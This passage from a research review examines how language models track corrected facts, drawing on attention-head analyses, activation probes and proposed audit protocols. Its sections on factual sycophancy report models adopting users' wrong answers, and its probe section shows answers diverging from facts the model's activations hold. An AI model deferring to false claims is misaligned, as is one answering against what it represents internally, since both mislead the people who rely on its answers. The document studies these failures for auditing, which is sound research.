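| Output of the late MLPs | 13.2% |

The high recovery from late layers is partly unavoidable, because late activations already contain much of the answer. Changing only the old keys gives a more specific result, closing about half of the gap. In the successful run, though, the keys came from lines about other variables, so copying them marks 4 and 7 as never having been values of x. This confirms that the old values compete through their keys, but it doesn't show how the model could distinguish a newer value of x from an older one.

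Replacing the current key may have caused the loss because the original key marked the line as an update. In the failed prompt, the line that sets x to 2 follows two earlier values of x, so its key could carry that information. In the successful prompt, the line is the first mention of x, so the copied key would lack it. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They could examine individual heads more thoroughly in Pythia-160M, a model with only 144 of them. They ranked the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another. Replacing the top twelve recovered 81% of the effect of replacing all 144. Two heads in layer 8 illustrate what goes wrong:

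| | Correct answers | Old-value errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Head 10:** lead of the current value's score over the strongest old one | 1.70 | −0.26 |
| Attention to the current value | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Support for the current word in its value vector | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| **Head 2:** lead of the current value's score over the strongest old one | 1.86 | −6.31 |
| Attention to the current value | 0.57 | 0.08 |
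| Support for the current word in its value vector | 0.20 | 0.18 |

On failures, both heads attended much less to the current value, but what they would have copied from it hardly changed. This is the clearest example of a model retaining a fact but failing to select it. In head 2, the problem was mainly in the keys. Replacing the inputs used to compute them recovered 75% of the gap between the two answers, compared with 6% for random inputs from the same layers.

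Removing the attention heads that promoted old values corrected 38.4% of 73 errors, compared with 8.7% for random sets of heads from the same layers. Removing the heads that favoured the current value changed only 4% of correct answers to an old value, compared with 3% for random heads. Other components may have compensated for the removed heads, or the ranking of heads may have missed the ones that matter.

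Pythia-160M also retains less than the larger models. After adjusting for prompt length, the probability its probe assigned to the current value was 32 percentage points lower when the model failed than when it answered correctly. Its errors therefore probably reflect both poor selection and some loss of information.

### Why a repair at the update does not last

Guo and colleagues also repaired Pythia-160M at the moment of the update by copying in the current value's key from a matching dialogue that the model answered correctly. When the question came immediately after the update, the repair corrected 92.8% of failures. When the rest of the conversation, including a later mention of the old value, came before the question, it corrected only 8.7%. Repairing the query instead of the key corrected 77% and 6% of failures, respectively.

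A test that asks for Maria's day right after the correction could therefore pass a model that will get it wrong ten messages later. In a related analysis of 121 failures, the model already favoured the old value right after the update in 39 cases, and switched to it only later in the conversation in the other 82. The probability the probe assigned to the current value fell from 0.81 after the update to 0.35 at the final question, still above the control's upper limit of about 0.22.

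The two results are not fully consistent. If most failures appear only later, many should have needed no repair when the question came early. Yet none of the failures in the repair experiment disappeared in a check where the researchers copied in unchanged activations. The two analyses may have used different sets of prompts.

The evidence on when failures occur comes from this one small model, because the larger ones made too few errors in the same test. Llama-8B gave an old value in 2 of 72 trials. However, Dokme and Heck found a similar change in larger models. They measured how much a model's preference between two values depended on where the user had stated each one. At the update, all eight models depended more on the new statement. Four turns later, four showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old statement. The measure covers only the user's two statements,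 so a model could also have carried the new value forward in later tokens.

### How several old values can outweigh the current one

To explain how a current value can lose without disappearing, Guo and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single layer. It has a simplified copying rule, under which the probability of answering with a value equals the attention on that value. Suppose the current value has an attention score that is higher by s than the score of each of k old values. If each old value scores c, the current one scores c + s, and its share is

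exp(c + s) / (exp(c + s) + k × exp(c)) = eˢ / (eˢ + k)

The common factor exp(c) cancels, so only the lead and the number of old values matter. With s = 1, eˢ is about 2.72:

| Old values (k) | Share of the current value with a lead of 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 16 | 15% |

The current value has the same score in the first row and the last, but the last row has more old values. To keep a 90% share against k old values, it needs a score s such that eˢ = 9k. With 16 old values, eˢ = 144, so s = ln 144 ≈ 5. Each doubling of the number of old values raises the required score by 0.69.

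Maria has only one old day, so a lead of 2.2 is enough for 90%. This fits the finding that capable models rarely fail after a single plain correction. A model could also avoid the problem if the current fact's lead grew as updates accumulated.

The formula does not explain every error. With 16 old values and a lead of 1, each old value has a share of about 5%, so the current value is still the most likely single answer. Guo and colleagues generally had the models give their most likely answer, so the one-layer model would never make an error as long as the current value scored higher than every old one. For an error to occur, at least one old value has to match or exceed the current value's score, as happened in the Pythia heads. When scores vary, this becomes more likely as the number of old values grows.

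Position can cause such a reversal. Many models use rotary position encoding, which makes an attention score depend on distance through a sum of waves. In an example with a single wave that repeats every ten tokens, the score at distance d is cos(2πd / 10). With the current value at distance 1 and an old one at distance 5, the scores are 0.81 and −1, so the current value gets about six times as much attention. If five more tokens separate both values from the question, the distances become 6 and 10 and the scores −0.81 and 1, so the old value gets about six times as much attention instead. Real heads combine many waves and can learn to give recent text more attention over the distances they usually encounter, but the encoding alone does not guarantee this.

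The one-layer model leaves out most of a real network. It has no later layers that could correct or worsen a wrong selection, and no other heads that might select a different fact. It also assumes that the head copies perfectly and that no other text competes for attention. Its analysis of position further assumes that the keys of all mentions differ only because of distance. Measurements from the Pythia heads fit the model's general picture, but the researchers did not show that rotary encoding caused the reversals there.

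They also tried to predict the models' answers with a rule based on which subject a value belonged to and how recent it was. This rule correctly predicted 43.0% of Qwen's answers and 39.6% of Llama's, while a rule that used only the subject predicted 79.2% and 67.4%. The first rule used the models' internal states and was separate from the one-layer analysis, but its failure shows that the account is far from predicting individual answers.

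### Redirecting attention to the current value

If a model answers with an old value because it attends more to old values, shifting its attention to the current value should correct the answer. Guo and colleagues added β to the current value's attention scores and subtracted β from the old values' scores, in selected heads at the last token of the prompt. This multiplies the ratio of attention on the current value to attention on the old ones by e²ᵝ.

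In five models, the method adjusted β to each input. The target for the logarithm of the ratio was usually 4, which would give the current value about 55 times as much attention as the old ones together. If a head gave the old values twice as much attention as the current one, the logarithm was −0.69, and the method set β to (4 + 0.69) / 2 ≈ 2.35. It did not change heads that had already reached the target. In two other models, it used the same β for every input.

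As a comparison, the researchers left attention alone and stated the current value in an extra assistant message just before the question. Each model answered 960 dialogues:

| Model | Correct, unaided | With redirected attention | With reminder | Old-value errors that redirection corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% | 678 of 711 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% | 514 of 541 |
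| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 407 of 455 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (same β throughout) | 37.6% | 68.9% | 88.0% | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (same β throughout) | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% | 13 of 491 |

Redirecting attention preserved at least 98% of the already correct answers. In the five models with an adjusted β, it improved answers more than using random heads or random positions did, and shifting attention the other way made answers worse. So attention at the last token can determine whether these models output the current or the old value. This includes Llama-3.1-8B, even though its old-value share barely differed between right and wrong answers.

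The method required a rule-based program to find the current value before the model answered, using the possible values and the form of every update. The researchers acknowledge that this program could have answered the question alone. It also had a fixed rule that "still thinking about" was not an update, which pushed the models towards the researchers' reading of that ambiguous remark. The experiment tests whether attention can control which value a model uses, but a developer who could already identify the current value would often do better to state it. The plain reminder worked better than redirecting attention in all four Qwen and Mistral comparisons where the table shows a large gain from redirection or almost none, and worse only in Llama and Gemma.

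Redirection clearly failed in Qwen2.5-14B, where it corrected only 13 of 491 errors. The researchers used a β of 2, which multiplies the attention ratio by about 55 in each selected head. They chose eight heads that attended more to old values on failures, whereas in the five successful models they chose heads by how strongly changing them would affect the answer. The heads in Qwen2.5-14B may therefore have behaved differently on failures without causing them. The number of heads and the way of setting β also differed from those in the successful models, so the result does not show that larger models resist redirection. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model, redirection did no better than changing random heads.

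### Facts that a model holds while its answer departs from them

The probe for CICM had to learn which value answered a question. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a tool that reads facts from a text without needing a question. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", it should recover each person's occupation.

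One set of probes looks for names, countries, foods and occupations in the activations at each token. To decide which belong together, the tool measures how well their binding IDs match. The researchers found the relevant directions in three steps:

1. In a text about two people, they moved the binding IDs to the midpoint between them, so that the model could only guess which country belonged to whom.
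2. They nudged the activations at a person in direction x and those at a country in direction y, and measured F(x, y), the average probability of the right answer.
3. They calculated the second derivative of F with respect to x and y, which shows which pairs of directions restore the link.

When the researchers swapped two people's activations along only the 50 strongest of 5,120 directions, the model swapped their attributes. The tool then assigns each attribute to the name that matches it best.

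They tested it on Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Every text contained six facts about two people, and a result counted only if all six were right:

| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100% | 97% |
| Simple sentences after "Always answer the opposite." | 7% | 98% |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% |
| Short stories after the same instruction | 4% | 55% |
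| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% |
| Spanish stories after the same instruction | 6% | 24% |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer these wrongly | 0% | 9% |

The instruction made the model's answers much less accurate but barely affected the probes. The low scores on stories are partly due to strict scoring. A more lenient score, which divides the number of facts on both the probes' list and the true list by the number on either list, is 90% for English stories and 68% for the model trained to answer wrongly.

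These results show that a model's activations can hold the right facts while its answers differ from them. However, a model needs to know a fact to give its opposite, so the fact is expected to remain in the activations after the instruction. In an old-value error, nobody has asked for a wrong answer. A third test, on gender stereotypes, is closer to this kind of unintended mistake. The text stated each person's gender and occupation, but the model tended to answer with the stereotype. The probes were less biased than the answers but still showed some bias, so the stereotype had apparently affected how the model linked the facts as well as how it used them.

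Feng and colleagues leave changing facts for future work. Their procedure outputs a fact for every attribute it finds and never withdraws one. Even if the probes worked perfectly on the messages about Maria, the procedure would output both that she leaves on Tuesday and that she leaves on Thursday.

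## How an audit of corrections could be built

The audit needs a standard for when an update is justified, and test cases with both justified and unjustified updates. For example, a model should change its answer if the user says Maria's flight has moved to Thursday, but not if the user says the capital of Australia is Sydney. If the audit counted only accepted corrections, a model that accepts whatever it is told would get a perfect score.

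### When an update is justified

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge an update by the evidence available when the model answers, not by whether the new answer turns out to be true. The model has no way to check in advance whether a reliable source happens to be wrong or a guess happens to be right. By this standard, a model should accept Thursday for Maria even if the user has misread the ticket, because the user's word is the best evidence in the conversation. The unsupported claim about Sydney is weak evidence against what the model learned in training.

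Many cases fall in between. For example, the conversation might contain the airline's confirmation for Tuesday, and the user might later write "Thursday" without explanation. Shapira and colleagues offer no rule for how much weight such claims deserve. The audit's designers could require the model to point out the conflict or leave these cases out of the score, but they should decide which before they see any answers.

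Other standards only partly determine when a model should accept a user's correction. *AGM-Bench* tests models against the AGM theory, a classical account of rational belief revision. The theory's Success rule requires anyone who revises their beliefs with a piece of information to end up believing it. This presupposes that the information deserves acceptance, so an auditor cannot use the rule to decide whether a model should believe a user. Another rule, Preservation, is more useful. It requires existing beliefs to stay in place when new information, such as Maria's seat number, contradicts none of them. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* requires only that a model not give way more often, on average, on answers it is more confident about. A model could meet that condition and still be far too deferential.

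A test cannot distinguish careful updating from automatic updating unless some of the corrections are bad. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a memory system that weighs conflicting reports by their reliability. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the system scored 69.62 with another model judging the answers, while a version that simply kept the latest value scored 72.46. The paper attributes this result to LoCoMo rarely containing contradictory reports of differing reliability, so weighing them had little chance to help.

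### What deference shares with useful updating

Researchers usually call a model's deference to a user's false belief "factual sycophancy", and they often trace it to training on human ratings, which reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues argue that it is part of a more general process in which models revise their answers in response to whatever information the conversation contains.

GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were given multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, with an added sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. Only the source of the claim varied. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from a credible source, such as a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool, than when it came from the user. They also followed it more often when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed third person. When the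 sentence said that the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, the models followed sources with higher stated accuracy more often. If the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to side with the source.

A model that agreed only to please the user should agree less when the user cannot see its answer. The researchers told the models either that the user would read the response or that only an independent grader would, and the user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. They also checked that the models took this instruction into account, using a separate task in which the best choice depended on who would read the response.

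The next comparison included questions that a model had first answered wrongly, and the added sentence now gave the correct option. These questions made up half of the set, so changing an answer was often right.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A test of sycophancy alone would favour Opus 5, but Opus 5 also rejected most suggestions from credible sources, including correct ones. Opus 5 accepted supported claims 6 percentage points more often than bare ones, and Sonnet 5 accepted them 20 points more often, so by that measure Sonnet 5 distinguishes better between the two. However, the ratio of the two acceptance rates is about 1.3 for both models. An audit should report both rates, because a single summary number could favour either model.

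Opus 5 may be less likely to change its answers, whoever contradicts it. To rule this out as the whole explanation, the researchers also compared each model with itself, using system prompts against sycophancy and, in open models, changes to the activations. These measures lowered both rates together, with correlations of 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

They then looked for shared components in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by setting weights to zero. For each weight w, they estimated how much its removal would increase the loss ℓ, which is higher when the model finds a response less likely:

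ℓ(with w = 0) − ℓ ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

The researchers averaged each weight's score over 512 examples in which the model had given in to a user. They protected the weights most important for ordinary answers, then removed the 1,000 highest-scoring weights from the rest, out of billions. None of the examples used to select the weights contained a claim from an outside source.

| | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
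|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed under user pressure | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Shift towards a user's wrong answer (log-odds) | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Shift towards a reliable source's correct answer (log-odds) | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network changed the first row by at most half a percentage point. Scores on most unrelated tasks stayed close to their original level, so general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation. In Llama, the useful shift in the last row fell by 53% and the harmful one above it by 35%. In Qwen, the useful shift fell by 25% and the harmful one by 42%.

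The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama were also in the original set. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% in Qwen and 85% in Llama, while a selection based on recalling facts gave about 1%. Suppressing deference may therefore also make a model less responsive to genuine corrections, so an auditor should retest both deference and responsiveness to corrections after every such change.

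The shared weights may simply help a model choose whichever option the prompt names, without weighing any evidence. The Llama results give this explanation some support. Pruning reduced the effect of a reliable source by 53% when the source named the correct option, but by 15% when it only said the model's answer was wrong. The Qwen results do not fit this explanation, because the reductions were 25% and 34%, respectively. The influence of a source's stated record does not fit it either.

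*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical paper, raises a different objection to earlier sycophancy experiments. A changed answer does not show that the model's belief changed, because the experiments do not independently determine what the model believed, what it treated as evidence, or how it decides what to report. The private grader addresses only one reason an answer might differ from a belief, the wish to please a reader. The objection matters much more for a claim about what a model has encoded than for a behavioural score.

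### When to update, keep or ignore

The overlap in weights does not mean that developers must accept the trade-off. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, reduced both kinds of error with one training method. Their benchmark, BeliefTrack, uses puzzles in which logic determines what a model should conclude after every message. In one of them, the model lists the circuit faults that fit all the instrument readings so far. A later message may correct a reading, which can make a fault possible again after the model had ruled it out. The benchmark counts three failures:

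- Failed Update: the correct conclusion changes after a correction, but the model does not reach it.
- Failed Stay: new messages add only redundant evidence, but the model does not keep to the correct conclusion.
- Failed Isolation: the model succeeds without an irrelevant remark and fails when the remark is present.

Training rewarded the model for overlap between its list and the correct one. Here are the failure rates of Qwen3.5-9B on the circuit puzzles, including after training on a different puzzle about number rules:

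| Failure | Original model | With instructions on tracking evidence | Trained on the other puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed Stay | 43.2% | 47.4% | 20.0% |
| Failed Update | 62.7% | 63.5% | 21.4% |
| Failed Isolation | 95.4% | 81.4% | 34.9% |

The training examples contained no irrelevant remarks, yet the model became better at ignoring such remarks. The failure rates look high partly because a case counted as failed if the model failed any of three attempts. If attempts were independent, a failure rate of 62.7% per case would correspond to about 28% per attempt.

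Corrections were harder when they came long after the mistaken reading, so an audit should vary the distance between the two. The researchers also asked the untrained models to rank the possible conclusions. Sometimes a model ranked a correct conclusion first but left it out of its answer. This resembles the selection failures with old values, although a ranking is another answer, not a measurement of activations.

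Some of BeliefTrack's labels would not carry over to ordinary conversations. Appeals to authority were the most damaging kind of irrelevant remark in the benchmark, where following one counts as an error. Shapira and colleagues instead treat a professor's word as evidence. The difference makes sense because BeliefTrack's circuit readings already settle the answer, whereas a travel agent may know something about Maria's flight that isn't in the conversation. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter too much could miss legitimate feedback.

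Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) wrote or generated 2,400 series of 10 to 50 conversations for *BeliefShift*, which covers changes over weeks or months. In some series, a simulated user changes their mind after seeing new evidence, while in others no new evidence comes up but the conversation could push the user towards another view. The model has to estimate the user's current position. When the models could retrieve earlier conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for following justified changes and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81.

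Myakala and colleagues conclude that models trade adaptability against stability, but their results support this only weakly. Apart from GPT-4o, the models that followed justified changes better generally also resisted drift better. The drift score is also questionable because it compares the direction of the model's change with the direction of the user's real change. When there is no new evidence, the user's real change should be almost zero, and if it is exactly zero, the formula gives a perfect score whatever the model does.

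Another of their measures would suit an audit better. It is the percentage of conversations with new evidence in which the model revises its estimate, minus the percentage of conversations without new evidence in which it does so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o 0.42, though both models are now about two years old.

### A proposed protocol

The proposed protocol below combines published methods. Its five steps include tests of a model's answers and of its internal processing.

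Step 1 is to write every conversation in three versions, with neutral text to keep their lengths equal.

| Version | What the user says about Maria's flight | Correct day |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | It leaves on Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Corrected | It leaves on Tuesday, then: "Correction: Maria's leaves on Thursday" | Thursday |
| Resolved only | It leaves on Thursday | Thursday |

A model that succeeds on the resolved version but fails on the corrected one has trouble with the correction. Failure on both versions has some other cause. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that eight models completed 90.9% of tasks correctly when a single message stated the revised task directly, 55.4% in dialogues of several turns with the original task, and 49.9% when the revision arose in such a dialogue. Most of the 41-point drop from the first condition to the last therefore came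 from the format. Without the results for the original task, the whole drop could be wrongly attributed to revision.

Step 2 is to ask a direct question, "When does Maria leave?", and a dependent one, such as "The cat sitter has to come the day before Maria leaves. Which day is that?" The answer to the dependent question, Wednesday, appears nowhere in the conversation, so the model cannot copy it. A model that relied on the old value would answer "Monday". Each question needs its own copy of the conversation, because otherwise the model's answer "Thursday" would come right before the dependent question and make it easier. In this test, Omar leaves on Sunday instead of Friday, because the next step needs Friday for another purpose.

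Step 3 is an interchange intervention. The auditor runs a second conversation in which the user corrects the day to Saturday, and copies its activations at tokens before the question into the Thursday conversation. The auditor then asks both questions. If the same information about the correction guides both answers, the direct answer should become "Saturday" and the dependent one "Friday". Neither conversation contained "Friday" before the question, so the model has to compute it after the copy. Copying at the word "Saturday" in the lowest layer would be equivalent to editing the text, so the copies should come from higher layers or later tokens.

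*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) reports a similar test of a multimodal model, which processes images as well as text. In one example, the model has to work out the number 2 and then add 3. The researchers copied in an activation from another run, in which the first number was 12 and the final answer was 11. If the model had used the copied number in its next calculation, it should have added 3 to 12 and answered 15. The predicted answer did not appear for any of the 16 pairs of prompts, in any of 24 combinations of layer and position. The model may have no usable record of the first number, or it may spread the record over several tokens, which the test could miss because each copy replaced the activation at only one token.

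Step 4 is therefore to repeat the exchange at many layers and tokens, singly and in groups. If the model rebinds at retrieval, the exchange may work only at the question's tokens. Those tokens differ between the two questions, so the auditor would need a separate copy for each. The auditor should also use a probe at every place to test whether the current day is readable there. With 32 layers and 10 tokens, there are 320 places to try, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 16 apparent successes by chance. The auditor should therefore choose the place with one set of conversations and confirm it with another. Oh and Demberg did this, using 100 prompts to find their attention heads and 300 others to test them.

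The probe, which has to recognise the day that currently applies, should be trained on conversations like those in the audit. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model's internal representations of what is factual shifted during a dialogue. In the last exchange, the user said the model was being evaluated and the model criticised its earlier replies, but this only partly reversed the shift. A probe trained on short, isolated statements could therefore give wrong results on a long conversation.

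Step 5 adds four controls:

| Control | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Other entity | "When does Omar leave?", with and without the exchange | Sunday both times |
| Random heads | Replace equally many random attention heads from the same layers | Little change |
| Mere repetition | "As I said, Maria's leaves on Tuesday", in place of the correction | Tuesday |
| Unsupported correction | "Omar guesses that Maria's leaves on Thursday, but he hasn't seen her ticket." | Tuesday, perhaps with a note that it is worth checking |

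The guess should be paired with a claim backed by evidence, such as "Maria's new ticket says Thursday," so that the auditor can report how often the model accepts each. A few false claims about public facts would test whether an unsupported assertion can override what the model learned in training, but these should be scored separately.

### An invented example

All numbers in this example are invented. An auditor of an open model uses 100 sets of matched conversations to choose where to make the exchange, then tests the model on 300 other sets.

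| Test | Expected answers out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Original only, direct question | 299 |
| Resolved only, direct question | 299 |
| Resolved only, dependent question | 291 |
| Corrected, direct question | 276 |
| Corrected, dependent question | 231 |
| Omar's day after Maria's correction | 297 |
| Repetition of Tuesday | 298 |
| Unsupported correction | 210 |

The model answered 291 dependent questions correctly when the conversation gave only Maria's current day, so it can evidently count back one day. When the conversation included a correction, it lost 60 of those correct answers, compared with 23 on the direct question. To find out why, the auditor groups the corrected conversations by the pair of answers the model gave to the direct and dependent questions.

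In 228 conversations, both answers were right. Replacing Thursday with Saturday changed the direct answer to "Saturday" and the dependent one to "Friday" in 196 of them, or 86%. Omar's day changed in two. Making the replacement at random places produced both new answers in three conversations. The correction therefore guided both answers in the 196 conversations. In the other 32, the auditor has not found what produced the right answers.

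In 48 conversations, the model answered "Thursday" but got the sitter's day wrong, answering "Monday" in 41 of them. After the exchange, the direct answer changed to "Saturday" in 43 of the 48, but the sitter's day changed to "Friday" in only two. The model selected the correction when asked about it but did not apply it to the sitter.

The model answered the direct question with "Tuesday" in the remaining 24. In three of these, it gave the right day for the sitter, which is too few to interpret. In the other 21, a probe decoded Thursday as the current day 18 times, compared with three expected by chance. The auditor copied queries and keys from the resolved conversations into these failed runs. This restored "Thursday" in 14 cases, compared with two when the auditor used random heads. The model had the current day available but usually selected the old one.

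The model also accepted Omar's guess in 90 of 300 conversations. An audit that tested only real corrections would have reported 92% acceptance and missed that the model also accepts 30% of unsupported corrections.

### From results to verdicts

The same reasoning gives a general table. Its verdicts apply to groups of conversations, because a probe's prediction of the day can be correct by chance in a single conversation.

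| Direct answer | Dependent answer | Internal result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Probes cannot read the current value at any place tested, though they can in resolved conversations | Not encoded |
| Old | Old | Probes read the current value, and repairing queries or keys restores it | Encoded but not selected |
| Current | Old | The exchange changes only the direct answer | Selected but not applied |
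| Current | Current | The exchange changes both answers and leaves Omar's alone | Applied |
| Current | Current | The exchange changes neither answer | Correct, but mechanism not found |

"Not encoded" is the least certain of these verdicts because it rests on a failed search. A different probe, or a probe applied to another token, might still find Thursday encoded as Maria's current day.

Classifying a correction as "selected but not applied" also depends on the resolved version, because a model that cannot count back from Thursday would get the sitter's day wrong for reasons unrelated to the correction. The answer "Monday", which follows from the old value, is better evidence of a failure to apply the correction than wrong answers in general.

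An exchange that also changes Omar's day does not support the "applied" verdict. It may have disturbed how the model processes weekdays in general, or the model may be using the latest day in the text for everyone.

### What a sample can support

Suppose that a better model makes no mistakes in 300 conversations. Its true failure rate p could still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce such a perfect result at least 5% of the time satisfies

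(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. That limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A 1% rate would still matter to someone who makes many corrections, because the chance of at least one failure in 100 corrections is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

When a sample contains failures, auditors can use it to estimate a range for the failure rate. The invented model failed to apply a selected correction in 48 of 300 conversations, or 16%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 21%.

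These calculations assume independent trials. If the auditor wrote only 30 scenarios and made ten versions of each by changing names and days, the versions of one scenario might succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the sample would count as 30 trials, and a perfect result would show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* notes the same limit in its own experiment, where 384 interventions used only 16 pairs of prompts. If all 16 were independent, the true success rate at a place where none succeeded could still be as high as 17%.

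A larger sample cannot extend the result to other kinds of conversation. An auditor who tests three hundred short chats about flights learns little about corrections in a month-long project, or about wordings they never tried.

### Which steps researchers have carried out

Each step has a published precedent, but on different models and often with a different kind of change.

| Step | Closest published test | Models |
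|---|---|---|
| 1. Matched dialogues | *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* | Eight models |
| 1. Full history or current state | Guo and colleagues, with operation logs | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 2. Direct and dependent questions | Chao and colleagues, with changes that users mention in passing | Several, including Qwen3.5-27B |
| 3. Exchange with a dependent result | *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, with no success | A 9-billion-parameter multimodal model |
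| 4. Sweep of layers and tokens | Oh and Demberg, with swaps between boxes | Gemma-2-9B, with circuit tests in three other Gemma and Llama models |
| 5. Random heads | Guo and colleagues | Several open models, most fully Pythia-160M |
| 5. Repeated old value | Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o |
| 5. Unsupported claims | Shapira and colleagues | Four commercial and two open models |

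The largest gap is in step 3, because none of these studies swapped one spoken correction for another and then checked whether a dependent answer changed to match. Nobody appears to have published the full sequence of steps for any one model, including a deployed assistant. Outsiders could run steps 1 and 2 and most of the controls on a deployed assistant through its chat window, but steps 3 and 4 require access to its activations.

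## How differences between model families limit an audit

An auditor who wants to swap one correction for another inside a model has to know where to make the swap. The right place depends partly on the model family (the models one developer releases under one name, such as Gemma, Llama or Qwen), so a test that works on a Gemma model can fail on a Llama model that handles the correction just as well.

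### Queries in Gemma, keys in Llama

In their puzzles about swapped boxes, Oh and Demberg found a group of attention heads at the answer position that helps determine which object the model retrieves. They then tested how these heads find the object. If the heads match binding IDs, the query should carry the target ID, and the keys should carry the IDs of the boxes and objects.

The researchers averaged over many prompts to find a direction that turns one ID into another, as Feng and Steinhardt had done with activations, but they did this separately for the heads' queries and keys. Shifting only the query or only the keys should send attention to the wrong pair of box and object. Shifting both should make the query and keys match again.

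The table shows how much each shift changed the logarithm of the ratio between attention to the wrong pair and attention to the right one. A change of 2.66 multiplies this ratio by about 14.

| What they shifted | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| Query | 2.66 | 0.26 | −0.46 | 0.18 |
| Keys | 2.08 | 0.29 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
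| Query and keys | −0.12 | −0.04 | 1.69 | 0.98 |

Gemma-2-9B fits the prediction: shifting either the query or the keys moves attention, and shifting both cancels the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the query has no more effect than shifting it in a random direction. Shifting the keys does redirect attention, and most of that effect remains when the query is shifted too.

A test developed on Gemma-2-9B could miss rebinding in Llama-3.1-8B because it changes the wrong vector. Suppose the test shifts the query and counts any change above 1 as evidence of rebinding. Llama would score 0.18, so the auditor would report that it does not rebind. But Llama solved 99% of the swap puzzles, and 40 of its 1,024 attention heads were enough to solve 84%. Shifting the keys instead of the query moved the strongest attention to the other pair in 36% of examples, compared with 12% for a random direction.

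The Llama result is puzzling, because an attention score is the product of a query and a key. If the query specified which ID to match, changing it should matter about as much as changing the keys. The query may specify the ID in a way that an average over prompts does not capture, and Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their method could miss such information. Or the heads may give more attention to certain IDs whatever the question is, so that the key shift works without any matching. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could check whether the key shift works as well from ID 0 to ID 1 as it does from ID 1 to ID 0.

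The results for Gemma-3-12B make it hard to call this a difference between families. Shifting the query had a tenth of the effect it had in Gemma-2-9B, and moved the strongest attention to the other pair in only 4% of examples, compared with 8% for a random direction. The joint shift cancelled the effect, but the effect was already small. With two models per family, all of different sizes, one clear case of query matching is not enough to describe Gemma models in general.

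Attention alone also doesn't show whether an intervention worked. When the researchers shifted only the keys at the box names, attention moved by 1.59 to 2.23 in the other three models, but the gap between the two objects' logits changed by at most 0.06. An auditor who looked only at attention would have judged the intervention successful, although it barely affected the answer.

### Architecture or training

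All four models are transformers, so the difference must come from something more specific, such as design details, size or training. Oh and Demberg do not identify the cause. Ravulapalli and Chadha found large differences in how many bindings transformers can keep apart, which gives some reason to suspect training.

Each prompt lists pairs of an entity and a task, followed by some unrelated text and a question about which task goes with one of the entities. Capacity here means the smallest number of pairs at which accuracy falls below the midpoint between guessing and the model's accuracy with a single pair. The test could not measure capacities above 24 pairs.

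| Models | Sizes, in parameters | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 3, 10, 24, 16 |
| OLMo-2 | 7B, at four stages of training | 16 at every stage |
| OPT | 1.3B, 6.7B | 10, 24 |

Pythia's capacity stayed between 3 and 6 as model size grew 29-fold. Across 29 models, the median capacity was 3 for those with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for those with newer recipes. But the groups overlap, since OPT-6.7B reached the maximum with an old recipe and OLMoE reached only 6 with a new one.

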